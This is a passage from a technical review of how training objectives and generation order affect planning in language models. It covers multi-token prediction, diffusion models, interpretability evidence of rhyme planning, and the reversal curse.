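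`4 1 7 3 3 9 7 4 1 7`

The next token should be 4. Two lookups can find it:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it. The last position, which holds the start, therefore picks up the goal, 1. By the same rule, the 1 in the edge 4 1 picks up 4.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the goal in the edge list. It finds the 1 in the edge 4 1 and reads off the 4 that this position has picked up.

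The network can represent this solution whatever its training objective, but next-token training initially moves the network away from it. At first, the untrained second layer averages over all positions. The target, 4, is always somewhere in the edge list and never in the second-to-last position, which holds the goal. Gradient descent therefore reduces the first layer's attention to the preceding position, although the solution depends on that attention.

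The second head corrects this. In the simplified model, it reads the first layer's output, bypassing the untrained second layer. Its target is the token two places ahead, which here is the goal and is always in the second-to-last position. The quickest way to lower this head's loss is for the first layer to attend to the preceding position. Because the attention weights depend only on the distance between positions, the first layer also learns to attend to the preceding position inside the edges. The second layer then only has to learn to match the goal to its edge.

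The proof trains the two layers in separate stages and fixes several of the weights in advance. It also covers only the case where the second head's target is the goal itself, which the prompt already contains. It therefore excludes arms of five nodes, where that head has to predict a node two lookups away from the goal when the model chooses an arm, though experiments show that training still works there. The idealized solution also can't finish a path, because once the model has written 4, the same two lookups return 4 again instead of 1, and almost no gradient remains to correct this.

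Huang and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on a million stars with five arms of five nodes. With next-token training, the model got 97% of its training examples right but only 20% of the test examples, the rate expected by chance. When it had to choose an arm, it attended mainly to the start. With three heads, it scored 100% on both sets and attended mainly to the goal, mostly in its third and fourth layers. This fits the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence for it, because any correct method has to use the goal. The attention maps do not show the model tracing the arm back node by node.

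### Does it help when copying is impossible?

Extra heads might help only because they make the copying shortcut less useful. To test this, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, in which the path forks at every node before the goal. Knowing the correct previous node still leaves two options, so the model can't find the path by copying. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, so blocking the shortcut doesn't fully explain its advantage. The comparison means less when the model is large and has ample data, because it can then memorize the limited number of distinct problems. The tree is also still easier to trace backwards from the goal, because each node has only one parent.

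Their other two tasks have no obviously easier direction. In 3-SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values for seven variables that satisfy 45 logical clauses. In Countdown, it has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11), but it has to choose that structure before writing the first number. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

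| Heads | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.40 | 60.27 |
| 2 | 28.17 | 60.36 |
| 3 | 69.50 | 63.20 |
| 4 | 63.10 | 62.09 |
| 5 | 82.83 | 62.75 |
| 6 | 82.00 | 63.17 |
| 7 | 87.47 | 64.93 |

The 3-SAT result is the best evidence that multi-token prediction teaches a model more than how to trace a path backwards. But seven variables allow only 128 assignments, few enough that a network might check many of them in parallel. The result therefore provides little evidence about problems with thousands of variables.

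The small gain on Countdown may be specific to Huang and colleagues' setup. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on 500,000 Countdown problems and inserted eight blank "pause" tokens before the answer to allow extra computation. Next-token training reached 33.1%, and multi-token prediction with a horizon of eight tokens reached 57.3%. The next-token baselines in the two experiments are so far apart that the gains aren't really comparable. Perhaps Huang and colleagues' model had already learned from next-token training most of what these methods can teach.

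Multi-token prediction can also lower accuracy. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained each model on paths through one fixed graph, which the model had to memorize. The hardest tests required routes that the model could find only by joining pieces of several training paths. On graphs of 100 nodes, a second head raised accuracy on those tests from 30.8% to 36.1%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 89.3% to 88.7%. On graphs of 300 nodes, a second head lowered accuracy on moderately hard tests from 56.2% to 50.1%. When the model had wider internal vectors, the second head raised accuracy instead, but only by about 1.5 points.

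Zhong and colleagues trace part of the problem to false edges. Suppose a training path runs 7-4-1, and node 5 also leads to 1 but has no edge from 7. The loss for predicting 1 two steps ahead rewards every node that leads to 1, so it makes 5 look like a possible step after 7. The effect was small in their experiments. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns more generally that better behaviour doesn't guarantee consistent internal states, since a model may still learn shortcuts that bypass the rules of its environment.

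In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, standard two-head multi-token prediction did worse than next-token training at every data size Zhong and colleagues tried. DeepSeek's variant did better than both. It predicts the future tokens in sequence, so each later prediction can use the correct tokens before it.

### Other ways to supply information about the future

Exact prediction becomes much harder with distance. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained a small model with 16 heads and found that the loss rose steadily from the nearest token to the furthest. They replaced the extra heads with a single one that ranks upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. A token that next appears $d$ places ahead gets a score of $W-d$, where $W$ is the size of the window, and tokens that do not appear in the window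 get no weight. The loss compares these scores $y_t$ with the model's own scores $\hat y_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}(y_t)\cdot\log\,\mathrm{softmax}(\hat y_t)$$

If the sequence ends with the path 7 4 1 8 2, the target weights after the 7 are about 0.64 for 4, 0.24 for 1, 0.09 for 8 and 0.03 for 2. The model gets credit for identifying the nodes on the correct arm even before it has learned their exact positions.

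Zuhri and colleagues compared the methods on 300,000 training graphs of each size. These are the percentages of test paths that each model got right:

| Training method | 3 arms × 3 nodes | 3 × 5 | 5 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two heads | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four heads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek variant, two heads | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
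| DeepSeek variant, four heads | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Predicting the order was the only method that solved the largest graphs. Multi-token prediction with four heads failed on them, but Huang and colleagues solved star graphs of the same size with three heads, a larger model and a million examples, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of multi-token prediction. Predicting the order seems to need less data.

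On ordinary tasks the advantage was less consistent. After further training on mathematics or code, the 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than next-token training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (55.6% versus 53.5%), but lower on the harder MATH problems (20.4% versus 21.7%). It also scored higher on one of two programming benchmarks and lower on the other.

Teoh and colleagues train the model to predict its own next internal state instead of future tokens. Let $h_t$ be the output of the final layer at position $t$. A small extra network predicts $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and the next token, and can repeat the step to predict later states. This network has no access to the prompt, so it cannot copy the next edge from there. Any information it needs about the rest of the path must already be in $h_t$, so training encourages the main model to work out the path early. The extra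 network is not needed when the model generates text.

With the original path-star setup of 200,000 examples and 100 node names, this method scored close to 100% on all three graph sizes tested, the largest of which had seven arms of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction did not do so on all three. On Countdown, the method scored 54.8% when predicting just one state ahead, while multi-token prediction scored 39.2% with the same horizon. With a horizon of eight, the two scored nearly the same, at 58.7% and 57.3%, so the method's main advantage on Countdown was that it didn't need to look as far ahead.

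The gains nearly vanished on general language. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose from 58.82% to 59.21%, and next-token prediction became slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues suggest that a clear benefit may require larger models, and report that training can be sensitive to the choice of optimizer.

A simpler approach edits the training data and leaves the model and the loss almost unchanged. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copy a later part of a sequence to an earlier point and put special markers around it. For example, the path 7 4 1 8 2 might become 7, then 8 between markers, then 4 1 8 2. They train on a mix of edited and unedited sequences. Models trained this way solved every test graph with arms of five nodes, even when the graph had 20 arms and the model did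 not write a subgoal first.

On two arms of ten nodes, ordinary generation stayed at 50% to 52%, close to chance. Accuracy reached 91% only when the model first wrote its own subgoal between the markers and the subgoals in training had varied in length and position. When the training subgoals always came from the same place, accuracy reached 57%. A model that writes a subgoal first chooses a later node before the first one. So on the longer arms, the training data helped mostly by teaching the model to write its answer in a different order.

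### Diffusion models fill in the path from the goal

A masked diffusion model can write the later nodes first without any special markers. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion and left-to-right models built on the same 12-layer transformer. Training used up to 50 million newly generated graphs, and no model trained on the same graph twice. They counted a model as having learned the task once it wrote more than 95% of paths correctly at ten checks in a row.

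Both kinds of model could learn the task, but the left-to-right models needed far more data as the graphs grew, and some had not learned it after 50 million examples. The amount of data the diffusion models needed grew much more slowly. Larger models of both kinds learned from fewer examples, but the left-to-right models still needed more than the diffusion models.

The order in which the diffusion models filled in the path explains why. Across 20,000 test graphs, they consistently started next to the goal and worked back towards the centre, so each new node took one lookup from a node already in place. Frydenlund's encoder-only model could also have used this order but did not, and it could produce a whole arm in a single pass. Trainin and colleagues' models depended on the order much more. On two arms of 20 nodes, their average accuracy per node was 99.96% when they filled in one node per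 pass, 99.6% with two, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. Apparently these models had learned to take short steps back from the goal reliably, but not to make long jumps.

The left-to-right models' accuracy jumped once, stayed level for a long time, and then jumped again to nearly 100%. The first jump came at the same point in training as the diffusion models' only jump. Trainin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model first learn to follow single edges. This is enough for a diffusion model, but a left-to-right model must also learn to combine the edges into a search.

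### Equal data needs on equal steps

The matched models differ in attention as well as generation order, so either could be responsible for the gap. Trainin and colleagues ran three variations that help to separate them:

- The answer is the path in reverse, so a left-to-right model can also start at the goal.
- The answer is only the first node after the centre, so a diffusion model can't fill in the later nodes first.
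- The prompt already contains the first two nodes of the path, so no choice between arms remains.

In each variation, both kinds of model needed about the same amount of data. If bidirectional attention by itself were the main advantage, the diffusion models should still have needed less. The gap appeared only when just one kind of model could avoid the long search, so generation order is the most likely cause on this task.

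The left-to-right models in these experiments also benefited from a loss that covered the whole sequence, including the edge list, as in the pretraining of ordinary language models. Most experiments on this task, including those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, train only on the answer. When Trainin and colleagues did the same, their left-to-right models failed to learn the task within 50 million examples. With the edge list included in the loss, the models exceeded 95% on most graph sizes.

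Why this helps is uncertain. Trainin and colleagues suggest that predicting the graph description forces the model to learn the graph's structure. For example, the start and goal come right after the edge list, and to predict them the model has to identify the centre node and the nodes that end an arm. These models still used next-token prediction, teacher forcing and left-to-right generation. Left-to-right models can therefore learn this task too, and the diffusion models' advantage on it is that they need less data.

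### Full-size models on planning benchmarks

Trainin and colleagues also compared released diffusion models (DiffusionGemma and Dream-7B) with left-to-right models (Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B) on three benchmarks, using examples in the prompt and no extra training. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and a set of 100 Sudoku puzzles, with DiffusionGemma in first place.

Trip Planning didn't follow this pattern. In each of its 1,600 problems, the model must plan an itinerary that fits the required stays and the available direct flights. Dream was competitive, but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the other models. Trainin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so the low score may not reflect poor planning.

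The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of generation order, because the models differ in size, training data, later fine-tuning and the way they generate answers. Trainin and colleagues say that it does not isolate a cause. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are the closest pair, because Google DeepMind made one from the other, but one of them had extra training.

### When neither direction is easy

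Trainin and colleagues argue that the diffusion models in their path-star experiments found an efficient shortcut rather than learning to look ahead. They therefore reject the conclusion that the results show diffusion models plan better.

Calling this method a shortcut is a little harsh, because working back from a goal is a standard way to plan. Here it gives the right answer on new graphs, unlike the copying that next-token training encourages. But the criticism is right that the result is limited, since following the only edge into each node does not show that a model can choose between several. When the task required only the first node, the diffusion models lost their advantage.

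Trainin and colleagues tried to remove the easy direction with a two-sided star, which has forks near both the start and the goal. The diffusion model learned this task efficiently too, by starting in the middle of the path and working outwards in both directions. This shows that it can adapt its order to the problem instead of always working from right to left. But the task still had an easy direction, because the prompt named the middle node and only one edge continued from there towards each end. Trainin and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model's advantage may disappear in problems that are equally ambiguous from every side.

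The other experiments offer only indirect evidence about such problems, because none tests whether free generation order helps when there are several options at each step in both directions. In the random graphs that Zhong and colleagues used, a node has about five incoming edges on average, so working backwards also requires choosing between edges. Multi-token prediction produced small gains and some losses on these graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained models with bidirectional attention to name only the next node on a path, and found that the models learned less reliably as the graphs grew. The large gain on 3-SAT suggests that free generation order may help, but those problems were very small.

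Even when an easy order exists, a model that generates in blocks may not be able to use it. Trainin and colleagues split a ten-node path into two blocks of five. The prompt still included the goal, but the positions next to the goal were in the second block, so the model could not fill them in first. It generated the first block from left to right and worked backwards only in the second, after it had chosen an arm.

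## Evidence of planning ahead inside ordinary language models

Most of the experiments so far trained models only on graphs. Ordinary language models learn from varied text, some of which is hard to predict without an idea of what comes later. For example, to write "an" instead of "a" in the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model needs to have chosen "accountant", or at least a word that starts with a vowel, one word early. The question is whether models trained on next-token prediction plan ahead like this, and how far.

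### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for internal planning, meaning planning that a model does without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later, and
2. causes the model to write words in between that lead up to it.

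They call the first condition forward planning and the second, which is harder to meet, backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas" and use that representation two words later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not planning.

A model that improvises a poem, rather than planning ahead, writes each line word by word and selects a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Planning can produce the same line, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the network to tell which process the model used.

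### Probing and patching

Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers for every position in the text, called a hidden state. Probing means training a small classifier to read some piece of information from these states. The simplest kind computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets $W$ and $b$. If a probe can predict the last word of a line from a state that the model computed before starting the line, that state contains information about the word.

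This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model could only count 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting like this takes no planning.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular hidden state. Researchers run the model on two prompts and replace a hidden state in the second run with the corresponding state from the first. If the output changes to match the first prompt, the model uses that state. A related method, steering, adds a vector to the state instead of replacing it.

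Probing and patching can lead to very different conclusions. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced that token's state at every layer with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The models had little need to choose the animal early, since almost any animal can be "small" and "curious".

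### The carrot couplet

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which rhymes and makes sense after the first line.

To see how it did so, the researchers broke the hidden states down into features, components that tend to correspond to a recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison "like a starving" also disappeared, so the early representation shaped the middle of the line as well as its end, and the evidence satisfies both conditions.

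The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of the features. Outsiders can't determine which, because the model's weights are not public.

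### Rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which is much cheaper than finding features. For ten groups of rhyming words, they collected first lines that ended in each rhyme and averaged the model's hidden states at the end of those lines. To push a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they added

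$$v = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{ight}} - \bar h_{\text{ing}})$$

to the state at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In one example, Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one.

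To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. The model could use only the words that led up to the rhyme. All the models completed the line with the original rhyme more often than chance, and they completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as reliably. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, at least in models with a billion or more parameters.

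In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a more restrictive conclusion. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. The rhyme was eight tokens away on average. On general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the rhyme result does not reflect a general ability to predict text that far ahead.

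Ma and Rui then patched in states from a first line with a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched all layers.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In every other model, patching there changed at most 7% of the rhymes. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, they found that the rhyme depended on the last word in the early layers and on the line break from around layer 30. Attention heads move information between positions, and five of them accounted for most of the transfer. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is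 too large for the small sample to explain.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Maar and colleagues' measurements agree with Ma and Rui's where they overlap. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B. The two groups disagree about which position can provide evidence of a plan.

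An effect at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning by itself. Replacing the state of "fright" with the state of "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt, especially in the early layers, where the state contains little besides the word. A model that improvises would also switch rhymes, because it would read the rhyme from the end of the first line when it had to produce a rhyming word. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence, because the line break has no sound of its own. The model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line.

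But a model could plan without storing the rhyme at the line break. While writing the middle of the second line, it could look back at the first line's last word and choose words that suit the rhyme. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so their experiment can't rule this out. Maar and colleagues tested the words in between, so their completion test is the better evidence for backward planning in the other models. It isn't conclusive, because a first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness. If the second line stays on that subject, "light" becomes a likely ending even without a plan.

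Hanna and Ameisen's results for Qwen3 are harder to reconcile with universal planning. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme, boosted those for another and let the model write a new second line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and had the model complete each one while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words did not make the new rhyme more likely than the original words did.

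The results differ partly because of the tests. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so even a slight preference in the remaining words would show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, which may have hidden a small effect. Qwen3 models probably do shape their lines towards a rhyme, but only weakly.

### Shorter plans

The evidence is clearer when the plan spans only a word or two. Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where Hanna and Ameisen expected it, while the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and boosting them where the model had failed made it more likely.

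When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature for "accountant" while holding the model's other features fixed, its effect on "an" became much weaker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through further steps in the network, which counts against the simpler explanation that the feature happens to favour "an" directly.

The small models could work out a number when they reached it, but did not use it to choose the verb before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should continue with "is 1". Small models got the number right but the verb wrong, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

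Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be partly responsible. If the model fails to predict "an" in training, it still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake has no further consequences. The first node of a path-star graph poses a similar problem, but the larger models did learn from ordinary training to plan ahead when choosing articles.

### Planning and improvising in the same model

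In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) try to classify individual predictions as planned or improvised. They look for a feature that favours a particular later token, then suppress that feature early. The model counts as planning if this changes the next token, changes at least one of the tokens in between and makes the later token disappear. It counts as improvising if the feature matters only immediately before the later token.

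Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the conditions for planning. The features for "habit" began to affect the output only at the last word, so Gemma improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its own in advance.

Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. One planned task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The program needed the index "1" near the end of the line, and a feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote "sorted". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

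Another case shows how easily this test can mislabel a feature. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, and the earliest "planning" feature was active on the word "find" in the instruction. A left-to-right model has not read what to find at that point, so the feature can't be a plan for this particular formula, though it may affect the output.

Before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, the same model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It often still planned, but towards the wrong token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines an ability to plan that the model already has. That is plausible, but the planned tasks may also have been harder.

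### How far ahead

Evidence for longer plans is mostly correlational. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict whether each upcoming event would be a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. The probes beat the base rate for at least four events ahead, but their advantage over predictors that used only the text so far was clear only for the next event. Beyond that, the probes may be picking up what any reader could guess from the story. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a model writing about a betrayal has already planned the later revelation.

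In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through graphs that contained two correct paths and a decoy. Before the next-token model answered, its states shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it did not choose as with the decoy. On longer paths the ratio fell to 1.45. This signal could mean that the model compares both routes before it chooses, but *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that such a signal can also arise because the state encodes relations in the environment, here the graph itself, or because the decoder has learned to reconstruct the alternative.

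Models that write out their reasoning don't seem to compute the result much before they reach it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) probed models as they worked out whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probe could sometimes detect a rough early guess.

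### A rhyme is not a search

Even the clearest rhyme results show fairly modest lookahead. Many words rhyme with "night", and a model can write a line that ends in almost any of them, whereas only one arm of a path-star graph leads to the goal.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long an arm models can trace in such graphs without writing anything down. The model had to name only the first node after the centre, and all arms in a training run had the same length. A small transformer trained from scratch beat chance on arms with three nodes after the centre but failed with four. This is consistent with the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan found, since their shortest arms had four nodes after the centre.

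Much larger pretrained models did only slightly better. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five nodes. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off, though Xu and colleagues could test it only with examples in the prompt. These limits are generous, because a model only had to perform reliably above chance for at least one number of arms.

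Models could solve longer arms than they could learn to solve by training on them directly. Those trained on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than chance, but those trained on arms of five nodes could solve arms of up to eight without further training. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward steps, the models solved arms of twenty nodes after only 20 training updates.

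## Facts learned in one direction only

The order of the training text also affects which facts a model can recall. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this kind of failure. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

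### The original experiments

To control what the model had read, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on short statements about these people, with 30 paraphrases of each. For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows the percentage of new questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly.

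| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50.0 is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.)

The model had not learned even a weak link in the reverse direction. Given a description, it rated the right name no more likely than a random name from the training set. The result was the same for all four sizes of GPT-3, and training the smallest on a larger set of 40,000 statements did not help. People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark.

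A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked the reverse question about these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This comparison is less controlled than the first because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

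### Recalling a fact and reading it

The reversal curse affects facts a model must recall from its weights. When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 could reverse it. Every size scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one.

Very small models can also fail to reverse a statement in the prompt. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 read a sentence about a father and son, then strongly preferred the wrong name when completing the reversed sentence. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest GPT-2 completed only 6% of such sentences correctly. After further training on 50,000 synthetic examples, it completed 99% correctly, including for people it had never read about. A left-to-right model can therefore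 learn to reverse a statement in the prompt.

When a user pastes a document into the prompt, the model can answer questions about its facts in either direction, but fine-tuning the model on the same document may teach it those facts in only one direction.

### Why one order teaches one direction

Take a text of two tokens, A followed by B. Left-to-right training minimizes

$$-\log p(A) - \log p(B\mid A).$$

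This loss rewards the model for predicting B given A, and never for predicting A given B. The missing probability does follow from the two that the model learns, by Bayes' rule:

$$p(A\mid B) = \frac{p(A)\,p(B\mid A)}{\sum_{A'} p(A')\,p(B\mid A')}$$

But the sum runs over every name $A'$ that could have come first. There is no reason to expect a network that must produce the next token in one pass to do this calculation unless its training rewards it.

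Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work out what happens in a minimal one-layer model, following an earlier proof from 2024. Let $Y_{u,w}$ be the score that a visible token $w$ gives to the output $u$. Then

$$p(B\mid A) = \frac{e^{Y_{B,A}}}{\sum_u e^{Y_{u,A}}}.$$

Training on A followed by B changes only the scores for what comes after A. The reverse question depends on the scores for what comes after B, whose gradient is zero. If all scores start at zero, $p(B\mid A)$ approaches 1, while $p(A\mid B)$ stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, however long the training lasts. This matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no more likely than a random one. The proof assumes that each score can change independently of the others, which is not true of a full network.

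Training order explains this failure better than the idea that models don't understand that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training small left-to-right models from scratch on invented families. For the people in the test, the training text said only that "A is the father of B". Asked for the son of A, the best models gave B more than 95% of the time. They had learned the inverse relation from other families, and this question keeps the two names in their training order. The models did much worse on questions that gave B and required A. The gap was about as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", where there is no inverse to understand. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap nearly disappeared.

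### Where the effect stands now

Recent left-to-right models that learn a new fact in only one order still fail almost completely when asked about it in the reverse order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on statements about parents and children. The model answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly in the trained direction and 1% to 3% in the reverse direction. The limit of 32 tokens per answer left it little room to reason first.

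Facts from pretraining show a much smaller gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To exclude facts that a model had never stored, they counted only those it could complete when given the original passage. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these when the question followed the order of the passage and 74% when the question reversed it. Every model but one did worse on reversed questions. The gap is probably small because pretraining text states many of these facts in both orders.

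The gap disappeared in multiple-choice questions, and nine of the models even did better on the reversed version. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it. This doesn't follow, because a model with only forward associations could also pass the test. Given a description and four names, it can start from each name and check whether it leads to the description, so the sum in Bayes' rule has only four terms.

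The same argument may explain why reasoning helps. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model find the stored fact. Reasoning could also let the model propose candidates and check each one forwards, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues generalize the problem in *The Factorization Curse*. Let $\sigma_0$ be the order in which training factorized the text, and $\sigma$ any other order. A model suffers from the factorization curse if

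$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)}\mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}).$$

For a true joint distribution, the chain rule makes the two sides equal. But a model may do badly on any order it didn't train on, and the reversal curse is the case where $\sigma$ puts B before A. The unequal scores Yao measured in LLaDA are a mild case. A more practical case is a model fine-tuned on a database of soccer players that lists each name before the player's statistics. It may be able to recite every entry and still invent names when asked which players match certain statistics.

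Kitouni and colleagues compared left-to-right training with the random masking used in masked diffusion on three tasks. The first was to recall made-up key-value pairs. The second used biographies of 10,000 invented people, and in the backward direction the model had to recall the name from the birth date. The third used real Wikipedia passages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Left to right, forward | Left to right, backward | Random masking, forward | Random masking, backward |
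|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up pairs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Biographies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

Masking almost doubled backward accuracy on Wikipedia, but it lowered forward accuracy somewhat, and the model still couldn't answer most questions. Backward accuracy also improved slowly, and on the biographies it was still rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. Scale didn't remove the gap either. Mistral 7B, a left-to-right model about 70 times larger than the others, scored 21% forward and 5.2% backward on the Wikipedia task, and its backward score had been about the same early in fine-tuning.

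BERT-style masking, which always hides the same share of tokens, scored only 21% and 22% on the made-up pairs. One reason is that it rarely hides a whole name, and when part of a name is visible, the model can guess the rest without using the description. At a masking rate of 15%, the chance of hiding all of a four-token name is 0.15⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. When the rate varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance is 1 in 5.

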